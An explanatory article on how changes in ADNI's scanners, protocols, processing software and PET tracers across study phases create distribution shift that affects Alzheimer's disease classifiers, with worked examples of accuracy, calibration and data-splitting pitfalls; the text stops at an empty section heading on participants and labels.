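# Distribution shift across acquisition years in ADNI and its effect on Alzheimer's classifiers

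## ADNI, Alzheimer's classifiers and the meaning of distribution shift

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) is a North American study that has followed older volunteers since 2004 with brain scans, memory tests and samples of blood and spinal fluid. Some volunteers have dementia, some have milder memory problems and some have neither. ADNI shares its data freely, and researchers usually use it to train Alzheimer's classifiers, which are programs that learn from scans with known diagnoses and then assign diagnoses to new scans. ADNI's scanners, protocols and volunteers have changed since the study began, so its later data differ from the data used to train a classifier on the early years. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift.

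### The study and its phases

*The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, 2024) traces ADNI's design to the failure of dozens of trials, by the early 2000s, to find a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease. Researchers suspected that dementia was too late a stage for treatment and wanted to test drugs on people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), who have a measurable memory deficit but still manage their daily lives. To do that, they needed standard ways of testing and scanning such people at many hospitals, and a better idea of how fast they decline. *Centralized Review of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias Biomedical Repositories* says the project began with discussions between Neil Buckholtz of the US National Institute on Aging and William Potter of the drug company Eli Lilly. Public agencies and drug companies then paid for it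 jointly.

ADNI's founders expected an effective drug to slow brain shrinkage, which would have made brain volume, measured by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a natural outcome measure for trials. *Overview of ADNI MRI* (Jack, Arani and colleagues, 2024) reports that enthusiasm for this idea has waned because treatments that clear amyloid, one of the two proteins that build up in the disease, turned out to speed up whole-brain volume loss. ADNI nevertheless continued to collect MRI scans in successive phases: ADNI1 from 2004 to 2009, ADNI-GO and ADNI2 together from 2009 to 2016, ADNI3 from 2016 to 2023, and ADNI4 from 2023. Each phase has its own scanning protocol and recruitment aims, and some participants, known as rollover participants, continue from one phase into the next.

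Weiner reports in *ADNI* (2025) that the study has enrolled more than 2,400 people, releases its data without embargo and has contributed to over 5,500 publications. In April 2024 its archive held 17,141 scan series of the type that most classifiers use. No hospital archive is as easy to obtain, so many studies use ADNI. *Comparative Diagnostic Accuracy of AI-Assisted Fluorine-18 Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of programs that separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using MRI or positron emission tomography (PET), which images a radioactive tracer. Twenty-eight used ADNI alone and five more combined it with local data. Anything peculiar to ADNI's acquisition years could therefore affect most of the field's results.

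### From scan to label

A T1-weighted MRI is a three-dimensional picture of anatomy, built from small cubes called voxels, typically about a millimetre across. White matter appears bright, grey matter darker and fluid nearly black, so software can trace the borders between tissues and measure the volume of a structure or the thickness of the cortex. In Alzheimer's disease, atrophy, or loss of tissue, appears as a smaller hippocampus (a temporal lobe structure needed for forming memories), a thinner cortex and larger fluid spaces. The scan does not show amyloid. Voxel brightness has no fixed unit and depends on the magnet, the settings and the software that reconstructs the image, as well as on the tissue.

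ADNI's labels come from clinicians, who use interviews and cognitive tests to classify participants as cognitively normal (CN), having MCI, or having dementia attributed to Alzheimer's disease (AD). The cutoffs between groups can be one point apart. For a volunteer with 16 years of education, ADNI1 required a score of nine or more out of 25 on recalling a short story for the CN group, and eight or less for the MCI group.

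Most classifiers that predict the label from the scan are convolutional neural networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe the usual sequence of layers in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Neuroimaging-Based Brain Disorder Analysis*. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the volume. At each position, it multiplies the voxels by the weights and adds up the products, and these sums form a map of where a local pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink the maps so that later convolutions cover larger stretches of brain. Fully connected layers then reduce the maps to three scores, which a final function converts into probabilities that add up to one. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring these probabilities closer to the recorded diagnoses, and the patterns that help it do so need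 not be atrophy.

A vision transformer first cuts the volume into blocks. The depression classifier in *A Dual Cross-Attention Graph Learning Framework For Multimodal MRI-Based Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) uses blocks of 32 voxels a side and turns each into a list of numbers. A step called self-attention then replaces each block's list with a mixture of the lists from all blocks, weighted by how well the lists match. After six rounds, an extra list that has gathered information from the whole volume helps determine the label. Distant regions can therefore influence each other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring voxels. Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, trained a three-dimensional vision transformer to sort ADNI's T1 scans into AD, MCI and CN.

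The task so far has been diagnosis, which means classifying a person's condition at the time of the scan. Predicting which people with MCI will progress to dementia is harder. According to the *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection*, about three quarters of published studies report accuracy above 90%, with AD against CN the easy comparison, while accuracy is typically 70 to 85% for telling MCI from CN and for predicting progression. The progression label also depends on the length of follow-up. About 16% of ADNI1's MCI group progressed each year. At a constant rate, 16% would count as progressors after one year and about 41% after three. People scanned recently have had less time to progress, so the label can drift with acquisition year even if the patients are no different.

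### Acquisition, composition and concept shift

Write x for a scan and y for its label. Let P_old(x, y) be the probability of meeting a given pair in the earlier years and P_new(x, y) the same for the later ones. Distribution shift means that the two differ. Probability theory allows the joint distribution to be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

The first version combines how common each kind of image is with the probability of each diagnosis given the image, P(y | x), which is what a classifier estimates. The second combines how common each diagnosis is with the distribution of images among people who have it.

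Much of the literature works with the first version. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays put, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) puts both new scanners and new patient populations under that heading. For ADNI this is too coarse, because a new scanner and a new kind of volunteer call for different remedies. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, pull the two apart by adding a third variable, z, the person's true anatomy, which the scan measures imperfectly. They also offer a test for which way the causes run: would editing the image have changed the label? For ADNI's clinical labels it would not. The disease lies behind both the atrophy and the diagnosis, and the suitable factorisation runs from label to anatomy to image:

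P(x, z, y) = P(x | z) · P(z | y) · P(y)

*Acquisition shift* is a change in P(x | z), which means the same brain gives a different image. Suppose a woman has a scan at a field strength of 1.5 tesla (T) and another a week later at 3T. Her hippocampus has not changed, but the voxel values have, so a classifier might label the first scan MCI and the second CN.

*Composition shift* is a change in who is in the data. If half of an early sample has AD but only a tenth of a later one does, P(y) has changed, which is usually called prevalence shift. The share of each diagnosis can also stay fixed while the people in each group change. For example, the AD group may become younger, which changes its typical anatomy, P(z | y).

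*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between scan and label, P(y | x), because the rule for assigning the label has changed. For example, Aisen and colleagues report that when ADNI added PET scans that reveal amyloid, about 25% of the people in its mild dementia group had none. If "AD" were reserved for people with amyloid, the same MRI scans from those people would need a different label.

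A change in P(y | x) does not by itself prove concept shift. Suppose a certain degree of hippocampal shrinkage is twice as common in AD as in CN. If the sample holds equal numbers of each, a scan that shows this shrinkage has a two-in-three chance of coming from an AD patient. If only one person in five has AD, the chance is one in three. By Bayes' theorem, the lower prevalence of AD halves the probability even though clinicians still apply the same diagnostic rules, so this is prevalence shift. Concept shift would mean that the same person, with the same scan and test results, would get a different diagnosis today.

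Some changes can still be classified in two ways. ADNI1 required an MCI participant's story recall to be about 1.5 standard deviations below the norm for their education. In 2010 ADNI-GO began to enrol people only about 1.0 below, as "early MCI". A man with a memory complaint who scored 1.2 below would have been excluded from ADNI1, because his recall was too good for the MCI group and his complaint ruled him out as a control. ADNI-GO could enrol him as MCI. Within the database this is composition shift, because a new kind of person was added and no existing scan changed its label. It is concept shift among older people in general, because the boundary of MCI moved. Whichever term is used, a classifier trained on ADNI1 has no examples of such people, and giving more weight to some of its old scans cannot supply them.

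Different kinds of shift can also occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a model that outlines brain tumours, developed on 3T research scans of mostly older patients and then used on scans from ordinary 1.5T scanners, where both the images and the patients differ. An acquisition year in ADNI likewise combines several changes.

### Measuring accuracy and confidence

Take a three-way classifier and 100 invented scans:

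| True label | Called CN | Called MCI | Called AD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| MCI | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| AD | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of correct labels, here 74%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with a condition whom the classifier identifies, which for AD is 4 of 10, or 40%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier does not label as having it, which for AD is 90 of 90, or 100%. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the classes, (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.65, so the small AD group counts as much as the large CN group.

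Macro-F1 also takes account of precision, the share of scans given a label for which that label is correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For CN, precision and recall are both 0.80, so F1 is 0.80. For MCI, precision is 30/46 and recall is 30/40, so F1 is 0.70. For AD, precision is 1.00 but recall is only 0.40, so F1 is 0.57. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of these three F1 scores, 0.69.

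These measures respond differently to a change in prevalence. If the classifier behaves the same within each true class but is tested on 20 CN, 40 MCI and 40 AD scans, accuracy drops from 74% to 62% and macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.63, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.65. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns of this dependence and finds that accuracy and F1 are among the measures medical imaging studies report most often. A fall in accuracy between two ADNI phases could therefore come entirely from a change in the mix of diagnoses.

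Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), does not depend on the cut-off between labels. For AD against CN, it is the probability that a randomly chosen AD scan gets a higher AD score than a randomly chosen CN scan; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Studies with three classes usually average several such comparisons. Wang and colleagues pooled results for structural MRI and found an AUC of 0.94, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 92% for AD against normal. Since AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high after every score has drifted upwards and the old cut-off has stopped working.

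Calibration concerns whether the scores deserve belief as probabilities. A calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), in the form that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) set out for neural networks. It sorts predictions into bins by the confidence in the chosen label, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

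ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose the 100 predictions in the table fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 48 are correct (0.80). The second has 40 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 26 are correct (0.65). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, because overconfidence in the first bin does not cancel underconfidence in the second.

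ECE depends on the number of bins used to compute it. Nine example predictions in *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) have an ECE of 0.104 with five bins and more than 0.17 with ten. A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. One that called every scan in the table CN with 50% confidence would have an ECE of zero, because half of the scans are CN. On the second sample, where 20 of 100 scans are CN, its ECE would be 0.30.

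### Why a random split hides the year

The standard way to test a classifier is to set some of the data aside at random. *Brain Latent Progression*, which presents a model that predicts how a brain will change, did this with 11,730 scans of 2,805 people, pooled from ADNI1, GO, 2 and 3 and two other studies. It assigned people at random, 80% to training, 5% to tuning and 15% to testing, and also tested the model on a separate cohort. If scans are assigned individually instead, one person's scans can end up in both the training and test sets. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* lists this error among those that inflate the results of ADNI studies.

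But splitting by person does not separate earlier data from later data. If a share w_t of the pooled data comes from year t, the training and test sets are both drawn from the same mixture, Σ w_t · P_t(x, y). Scanners from 2008 and 2020 appear in both sets in about the same proportions, so the difference between P_old and P_new does not show up as a difference between training and test data.

Breaking down the results of a random-split test by year does not show how well a classifier trained on early scans would work on later ones. For example, a classifier trained on both early and late scans might be wrong on 10% of the early scans and 12% of the late ones, but wrong on 25% of the late ones if trained on early scans alone. A random split can measure the first two error rates. Measuring the third requires keeping the late scans out of training, as a time-split test does. Of the 38 studies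 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only five tested their classifier on external data of any kind.

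## How scanners and protocols changed

Many of the differences between ADNI's early and late scans are deliberate. ADNI revises its MRI protocol at the start of each phase to keep up with the equipment in hospitals. Hospitals add to this acquisition shift between revisions when they install software updates, buy new head coils and replace scanners on their own schedules.

The table lists the main changes to the T1 scan, as Jack and colleagues describe them. ADNI also releases measurements of brain structures, made from T1 scans with the program FreeSurfer. The last column gives the FreeSurfer version used.

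| Phase | Field strength | T1 scans in an exam | FreeSurfer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | 1.5T; about a quarter of participants also at 3T | The same scan twice | 4.3 for 1.5T scans, 5.1 for 3T scans |
| ADNI-GO/2 | 3T for new participants, 1.5T for rollovers from 1.5T | One standard, one accelerated | 5.1 |
| ADNI3 | 3T | One accelerated | 6.0 |
| ADNI4 | 3T | One standard, plus one with compressed sensing at equipped sites | 7.4 |

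A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic works to keep the scans comparable. It writes a version of the protocol for each manufacturer and scanner model, sends it to the sites as an electronic file so that nobody has to type in the settings, and checks incoming scans against it. This keeps the settings steady within a phase, but it cannot remove the differences between 1.5T and 3T images. Jack and colleagues warn that differences between scanners remain and that users of the data should adjust for them.

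### The planned changes

ADNI1 scanned at 1.5T because that was the usual field strength for brain scans in hospitals in 2004. Each exam included the same T1 scan twice in a row, because ADNI wanted to know whether averaging the two would improve volume measurements. Averaging two scans cuts random noise by a factor of √2, or about 30%. The scans are only a few minutes apart, so the differences between them also show how much a measurement varies when neither the person nor the scanner has changed.

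Geometric distortion took more work to correct. A scanner locates signals using magnetic fields whose strength should change evenly across the head. The change is less even towards the edges, which stretches or squeezes the image there, and the overall scale can drift over time. Most scanners could not correct for this when ADNI began, so ADNI designed a phantom, an object of known dimensions, which sites scanned at the end of every participant's exam. *A single nucleotide polymorphism associated with reduced alcohol intake*, a genetic study that used ADNI scans, lists the four corrections that the Mayo Clinic applied afterwards: one for warping, two for uneven brightness across the image, and one for scale errors, which the phantom revealed.

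About a quarter of ADNI1's participants also had scans at 3T. According to ADNI (2018), these followed essentially the same protocol, so they allow a nearly controlled comparison of the two field strengths in the same brains. The timing matched less closely. In *Automated Template-Based Hippocampal Segmentations from MRI*, Macdonald, Leung and colleagues (2014) found 28 people with AD and 50 controls who had scans at both strengths on entry and again a year later. They excluded nine because the time between their first and second scans differed by more than 60 days between the two field strengths.

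By 2009, 3T had become the usual field strength at academic hospitals, and ADNI-GO/2 adopted it for everyone newly enrolled. The stronger magnet roughly doubles the signal-to-noise ratio and changes the contrast between grey and white matter. After a radio pulse, the magnetisation of white matter recovers faster than that of grey matter, and a T1 scan shows this difference as brightness. Recovery takes longer at 3T, so the same timing produces different contrast. Some artefacts also become more conspicuous, including distortions where tissue meets air, such as near the temporal lobes.

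Even the 3T scans from the first two phases were acquired with different settings. *Cortical atrophy mediates the accumulating effects of vascular risk factors* gives the settings for GE scanners. The flip angle, which is how far each radio pulse tips the magnetisation, rose from 8 degrees in ADNI1 to 11 degrees in ADNI-GO/2, and a timing setting fell from 650 to 400 milliseconds. Both settings affect the difference in brightness between tissues.

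Participants who began on a 1.5T scanner in ADNI1 stayed on 1.5T in ADNI-GO/2. This kept each person's scans comparable, but it means the scan year alone does not determine field strength. In 2012, for example, new volunteers were scanned at 3T, while participants continuing from ADNI1 were usually scanned at 1.5T. Field strength in those years therefore correlated with time in the study, and a classifier can exploit that correlation.

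Each ADNI-GO/2 exam contained a standard T1 scan and an accelerated one. An MRI scanner does not record an image directly. It records the image's spatial frequencies line by line and computes the image from them, and acceleration saves time by skipping some of the lines. The head coil holds several receivers, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, and software uses these differences to work out what the missing lines would have contributed. If the scanner records one line in R, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) falls:

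SNR_accelerated = SNR_standard / (g · √R)

Here g is at least 1, and it is higher where the receivers' signals are hard to tell apart, which tends to be deep in the head. With R = 2, as in ADNI, noise relative to the signal rises by at least 41%, and the increase is likely to be above average around the hippocampus. But the scan takes about five minutes instead of nine, so people have less time to move.

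An unfiltered download of ADNI's T1 scans over-represents the older phases relative to the number of exams. By April 2024, 6,053 T1 series from ADNI1, 8,415 from ADNI-GO/2 and 2,673 from ADNI3 had passed quality control. Sites acquired other scan types once per exam, and the counts for those were 3,140, about 4,300 and about 2,400, respectively. ADNI1 and ADNI-GO/2 therefore contributed about two T1 series per exam, and ADNI3 only about one. Counting series instead of exams gives the older scanners roughly twice as much weight relative to ADNI3.

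During ADNI-GO/2, manufacturers began to correct warping and uneven brightness on the scanner itself. ADNI found that it could correct for drifts in scale by aligning a person's scans with one another. By the end of ADNI2, sites no longer scanned the phantom with each participant. An early scan and a late one may therefore both count as "corrected" even though a central laboratory processed the first and the manufacturer's software processed the second.

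ADNI3 moved everyone to 3T, so rollover participants who had stayed at 1.5T since ADNI1 switched field strength partway through their series of scans. ADNI3 also used an accelerated T1 scan. *Reliability of structural MRI measurements* (Hedges, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings for one GE model, on which voxels shrank from 1 × 1 × 1.2 mm in ADNI2 to 1 mm cubes in ADNI3. Making voxels a sixth smaller reduces their signal by a sixth, other things being equal, but edges become sharper because fewer voxels straddle a border and blend grey matter with fluid. Sites with newer equipment used more advanced versions of two other scan types, but ADNI's *MRI Scanner Protocols* for this phase kept the T1 scan the same for old and new scanners from a given manufacturer.

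ADNI4 adds a compressed-sensing T1 scan to the standard one. Compressed sensing records a scattered fraction of the spatial frequencies, then reconstructs an image that fits them and can be described with relatively few numbers. Random noise can't be described that way, so the reconstruction suppresses it, sometimes along with fine texture. Recording fewer frequencies also makes the scan much faster. In *Optimizing ultra-rapid compressed-sensing MPRAGE acquisitions for brain morphometry*, a T1 scan on a Siemens 3T scanner with ADNI3-type settings but no acceleration took 9 minutes 14 seconds. Compressed-sensing scans took between 47 seconds and 3 minutes 36 seconds, depending on how much data the scanner skipped.

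*Design and Validation of the ADNI MR Protocol* (Arani, Borowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that sites adopt the advanced sequences gradually, as they obtain the upgrades and licences. Whether an ADNI4 exam includes a compressed-sensing scan therefore depends on the site and the date. Users can easily avoid this shift by excluding the compressed-sensing scans, because sites still acquire the standard scan.

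To protect privacy, ADNI4 uses software to replace the face and ears with generic synthetic ones before releasing any scan type that shows a recognisable face. ADNI chose this method over plain removal because it disturbs later analysis less. Still, a classifier trained on whole-head scans from ADNI1 has learned from real faces, while the ADNI4 scans contain artificial ones. Removing everything outside the brain before training eliminates most of this difference.

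### How much field strength and acceleration matter

The effect of field strength on measured brain volume depends on the program used to measure it. *Robustness of Automated Methods for Brain Volume Measurements* reports average total brain volumes for ten patients scanned at both 1.5T and 3T, with three programs run on the same scans. With SPM, the average fell 4%, from 1,062 ml at 1.5T to 1,020 ml at 3T. With FreeSurfer it fell from 1,016 to 1,013 ml, and with FSL it rose from 1,042 to 1,049 ml. A classifier that works on voxels will have its own response to the change in field strength, which can't be predicted from these programs' results.

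Macdonald and colleagues found something similar for the hippocampus in ADNI's paired scans. Two trained people, blinded to field strength and diagnosis, outlined the left hippocampus by hand in 18 people with AD and 18 controls. A program also outlined it, by comparing each scan with a library of examples made at 1.5T. The group averages of the manual volumes differed by less than 1% between 1.5T and 3T, while the program's average was about 3% smaller at 3T. The program resembles a classifier trained on ADNI1, since all the program's examples came from the older field strength.

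The effect of a 3% shift depends on the task. In the manual measurements at 1.5T, the AD group's hippocampus was 25% smaller than the controls', so a 3% shift leaves most people on the same side of any sensible cut-off. The program's volumes separated AD from control about equally well at both strengths, with an AUC of 0.83 at 1.5T and 0.84 at 3T. But the program measured the controls' hippocampi as smaller at 3T, so a cut-off chosen at 1.5T could label a few more healthy people as having AD, an error that AUC does not measure. The same shift matters more for MCI, where atrophy is milder and volumes are closer to the controls'.

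*A Comparison of Accelerated and Non-accelerated MRI Scans for Brain Volume* (Manning, Leung and colleagues, 2017) used ADNI-GO/2's paired scans for a much larger test of acceleration. Each participant had both kinds of scan in one session on one 3T scanner. Among 840 people, the average brain volume was 1,066 ml with either scan. Among 645, the average combined volume of the two hippocampi was 5.2 ml with either scan, and the averages differed by 0.002 ml. Individual results varied more, with the two hippocampal measurements agreeing to within 0.15 ml, or 3% of the average volume, for about 95% of people. Some of that spread is probably noise that two identical scans would also have shown, but there was no ordinary repeat scan to show how much.

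Hedges and colleagues reached a compatible result with the actual ADNI2 and ADNI3 sequences. They scanned 20 healthy young adults with both and found that changing the sequence made little difference to FreeSurfer's measurements. Tilting the head forward, by about eight degrees on average, had a larger effect, and in one badly affected region the cortex measured 3 to 4% thinner. The volunteers were all under 32 and the scanners were all of one GE model, so the study provides little evidence about elderly patients scanned on mixed equipment. But together with Manning and colleagues' comparison, it suggests that acceleration is among the milder changes in ADNI's history, at least for classifiers that use volumes as input.

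Accelerated scanning changes whose scans are usable. Manning and colleagues rejected pairs of scans, one from entry and one from follow-up, if either showed too much movement. Over six months this removed 14% of the standard pairs and 7% of the accelerated ones; over twelve months, it removed 20% and 9%. Of the people who lost a standard pair, 82% had MCI or AD, compared with 71% of those whose pairs all passed. For accelerated pairs the difference was small and could have been chance. A study that discards blurred scans may therefore keep more people with MCI or AD after it switches to accelerated scanning, which would change its sample as well as its protocol. Two weaknesses of this evidence are that the standard scan always came first and that the person who judged the blurring could tell the two types apart.

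### Upgrades, new head coils and replaced scanners

ADNI's phases span about two decades, and few scanners stay unchanged through even one phase. *Analysis of Factors Affecting Quality in Structural Magnetic Resonance Images* describes two Siemens 3T scanners at a German institute that both had software updates in 2009 and 2011. One then had a major rebuild in 2018 and the other in 2022, each with new software, electronics and head coils. Researchers often have no say in these changes. In a multiple sclerosis study, *Whole brain and deep gray matter atrophy detection over 5 years*, the hospital decided to upgrade the scanner while the study was running.

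ADNI's *MRI Scanner Protocols* advises users to treat a person's earlier and later scans as incompatible after a change of scanner or a major hardware change, such as a new head coil. After a software update, the scans may be compatible, but the document warns that this could turn out to be wrong for some updates. The advice concerns following one person over time, but the reasoning also applies to classifiers. If two scans of the same brain are not comparable across a scanner change, scans of different brains are not strictly comparable either, although differences between people make the discrepancy harder to see.

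Drug trials have excluded data collected after scanner changes. For example, *Biomarker treatment effects in two phase 3 trials of gantenerumab*, which studied an antibody against amyloid, left out all brain volume and cortical thickness values obtained after a scanner change or upgrade. Developers of a classifier can rarely do this, because excluding every scanner missing from the training data would remove the later years in which they want to use the classifier.

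Identifying scanner and protocol changes takes work. ADNI says that the file headers contain nearly all technical information about a scan, and recommends using them to filter scans. But Manning and colleagues could not test whether the type of head coil affected their results, because the details were missing for many participants. Monitoring scanners with phantoms has also become harder. SCAN's *MRI Procedures Manual* (2022), from a US programme that uses ADNI3's T1 sequence, requires two weeks' notice of any upgrade and a phantom scan at the time. It also notes that ADNI's phantom may not fit inside head coils with 32 or 64 receivers, and allows any spherical phantom that does.

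The best way to measure the effect of an upgrade is to scan the same people shortly before and after it. Potvin, Khademi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade*, at three Canadian sites that were upgrading a Siemens Trio scanner to a Prisma. Three healthy men in their forties had 16 scans before and 12 after, three to five months apart. The contrast-to-noise ratio between the cortex and white matter rose by 30%. FreeSurfer's volume estimates rose by 1.9 to 6.4% in 16 cortical regions, although the men's brains could not have grown. Measured cortical thickness increased in 15 regions and decreased in two, including the left entorhinal cortex, which shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease.

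These percentages probably overstate the change in a typical region, because they cover only the regions where the change was statistically significant, and with three volunteers only large estimates could reach significance. Two of the sites kept the same type of head coil, while the third moved from 12 receivers to 20. Potvin and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of ADNI's own data, in which upgrades of 1.5T scanners raised total brain volume by just 0.33% on GE machines and 0.39% on Siemens machines.

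The change in contrast is more relevant to a classifier that works on voxels. After a standard correction for uneven brightness, the 30% rise in cortical contrast shrank to 0.3%. In the deep grey matter, however, the correction revealed a previously hidden 14% drop in contrast after the upgrade. The effect of the same upgrade can therefore look large or negligible, and can appear in different parts of the brain, depending on how researchers process the images before training.

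In *Estimating the effect of a scanner upgrade on measures of grey matter*, Medawar, Thieleking and colleagues (2021) studied many more volunteers, but they compared two separate scanners rather than one scanner before and after an upgrade. They scanned 116 healthy adults, mostly young, on an older Siemens 3T model, the Verio, and some weeks later on a newer one, the Skyra, with ADNI3's T1 settings on both. The hippocampus measured larger on the Skyra. The reported differences are 2.2% on the left and 1.7% on the right, but these figures seem to ignore the direction of each person's difference and so include ordinary rescan noise. If the differences follow a bell curve, the published test statistics imply a systematic shift of about 2% on the left and 1.3% on the right. Medawar and colleagues think they overestimated the effect of a real upgrade, because two separate machines differ in more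 ways than one machine before and after an upgrade. Their comparison is still the right one for ADNI sites that replaced a scanner outright.

Their study also reports the intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability that gives the share of all variation that comes from real differences between people. For the hippocampus it was 0.96 on the left and 0.97 on the right, which is excellent by convention. But brains differ so much in size that a uniform shift of 2% barely lowers it, so a paper can report "excellent reliability" across scanners that disagree systematically.

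The following table compares these effects with a year of Alzheimer's disease. The percentages for the two field strengths come from group averages.

| Comparison | People | Difference in hippocampal volume |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated against standard scan (Manning and colleagues) | 645 | Below 0.1% on average |
| 3T against 1.5T, outlined by hand (Macdonald and colleagues) | 36 | Less than 1% smaller |
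| 3T against 1.5T, outlined by a program (Macdonald and colleagues) | 36 | About 3% smaller |
| Newer against older 3T model (Medawar and colleagues) | 116 | About 1.3 to 2% larger |
| One year of AD (Macdonald and colleagues) | 18 | 3.2 to 4.0% smaller |

Manning and colleagues reported that 25 people with AD lost an average of 0.18 ml a year from both hippocampi combined. The change from the Verio to the Skyra would offset between a third and two thirds of a year's loss in a person with AD. Healthy older adults lose only about 1% a year, so for them it would offset more than a year's loss.

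This has happened in Friedreich ataxia, an inherited disorder that affects the cerebellum. *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia* followed people with the disorder, and the site upgraded its scanner from Trio to Prisma partway through. The cerebellum shrank by 0.7% a year when both scans came from the same scanner, but appeared to grow by 1.3% when the upgrade fell between them.

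*The development of structural covariance networks*, a study of children and adolescents, cites a smaller check of another Trio-to-Prisma upgrade that found a significant difference in only one cortical region, the right insula. The check involved 22 participants matched by age and sex. If it compared different people on the two scanners, ordinary variation in brain size could easily have hidden a 2% difference, so the result does not contradict the larger comparison by Medawar and colleagues.

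A change of manufacturer may matter more than any of this. Wittens, Allemeersch and colleagues (2021), in *Inter- and Intra-Scanner Variability of Automated Brain Volumetry*, scanned ten people, five of them with MCI or dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, twice on each of three scanners within two hours: a 1.5T Philips, a 3T Philips and a 3T GE. The settings were as similar as the machines allowed. Volumes from the two Philips scanners agreed almost as well as repeat scans on a single machine, despite the difference in field strength, but volumes differed more between manufacturers. With ten people and one scanner of each type, this is only a hint. If it holds generally, a site that switched manufacturers in the middle of ADNI3 may have caused a larger shift than ADNI's well-documented move from 1.5T to 3T, even though its scans from before and after the switch have the same phase label.

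Software updates are the hardest changes to judge because the scanner looks the same afterwards. Manufacturers design scanners for diagnosis by radiologists, who do not need brightness to stay constant from year to year. *Characterization of Portable Ultra‐Low Field MRI Scanners for Multi‐Center Structural Neuroimaging* found that noise and contrast on portable scanners varied with the software version. Some of this variation came from timing settings that users could look up, but an update can also change the shape of the radio pulses or the order in which the scanner collects data, which users do not control. Updates can affect ADNI's scanners in the same way, but the size of the effect can't be inferred from these portable machines, which have far weaker magnetic fields.

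*Spinal cord magnetic resonance imaging and spectroscopy detect early-stage alterations* reports that measures of water diffusion rose by 25% after a Trio-to-Prisma upgrade, and traces the rise to a single option that sets how the scanner combines the signals from its receivers. The new scanner was using a method that the old software did not offer. The cause could be found because five volunteers were scanned both before and after the upgrade. ADNI's built-in pairs cover field strength, acceleration and compressed sensing, but not the many local upgrades, for which the best evidence comes from outside ADNI.

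### Changes in processing software

Many classifiers take as input a table of volumes and thicknesses that a program such as FreeSurfer computes from the image. If s is the scan and f_v is version v of the program, the classifier receives x = f_v(s). A new version changes x even when s is the same file, so it changes P(x | z), the distribution of inputs for a given anatomy z, just as a new scanner would.

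The software version used for ADNI's released measurements changes with the phase and, within ADNI1, with the field strength. These choices were sensible at the time, since ADNI wanted the best version available. But the released tables don't isolate the effect of field strength, even for people scanned at both strengths, because the software version also differs.

A change in software version can be undone by running all the old scans through one version, given enough computing time. A scanner change can't be undone, because researchers can't go back and scan a 2006 volunteer at 3T. *Functional activity level reported by an informant is an early predictor* reprocessed its scans with version 7.1 because ADNI's measurements came from two versions. Hedges and colleagues also recommend using one version throughout a study.

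The reliability of FreeSurfer's measurements also depends on whether it processes each scan separately or first builds a template from all of a person's scans and measures each one against it. For scans three weeks apart, Hedges and colleagues found an average intraclass correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with separate processing, depending on the version, and 0.93 to 0.95 with the template. A classifier trained on template-based measurements will therefore receive noisier input when it is used to diagnose a new patient from a single scan.

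Corrections that scanners apply to their images can create the same kind of shift. In Medawar and colleagues' study, the Skyra corrected its images for warping by default and the Verio did not. Agreement on cortical thickness was lowest between the scanners' default images, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89. It rose to 0.91 when they applied one correction program to uncorrected images from both scanners. The default settings had added to the disagreement, but much of it remained, so warping was only part of the cause. Someone who downloads the default versions of scans from different years could also mix corrected and uncorrected images without knowing it.

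### PET

PET has changed even more than MRI, because the tracers changed as well as the cameras. ADNI1 mainly measured the brain's glucose use. A small group also had amyloid scans with Pittsburgh compound B, whose radioactivity halves every 20 minutes, so only sites near a production facility could use it. ADNI-GO/2 switched to florbetapir, which lasts long enough to ship, and ADNI3 added a second amyloid tracer, florbetaben, and a tracer for tau, the other protein that builds up in the disease. The amyloid tracers differ in how strongly they bind to amyloid and how much they linger in white matter, so the same amount of amyloid gives different readings. Newer cameras also produce sharper images, in which a small structure with high uptake looks brighter because less of its signal spills into the surroundings. ADNI blurs its PET scans to a common resolution, which reduces the differences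 between cameras but not between tracers, so there is still an acquisition shift when a classifier trained on florbetapir scans is given florbetaben scans.

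## How participants and diagnostic labels changed

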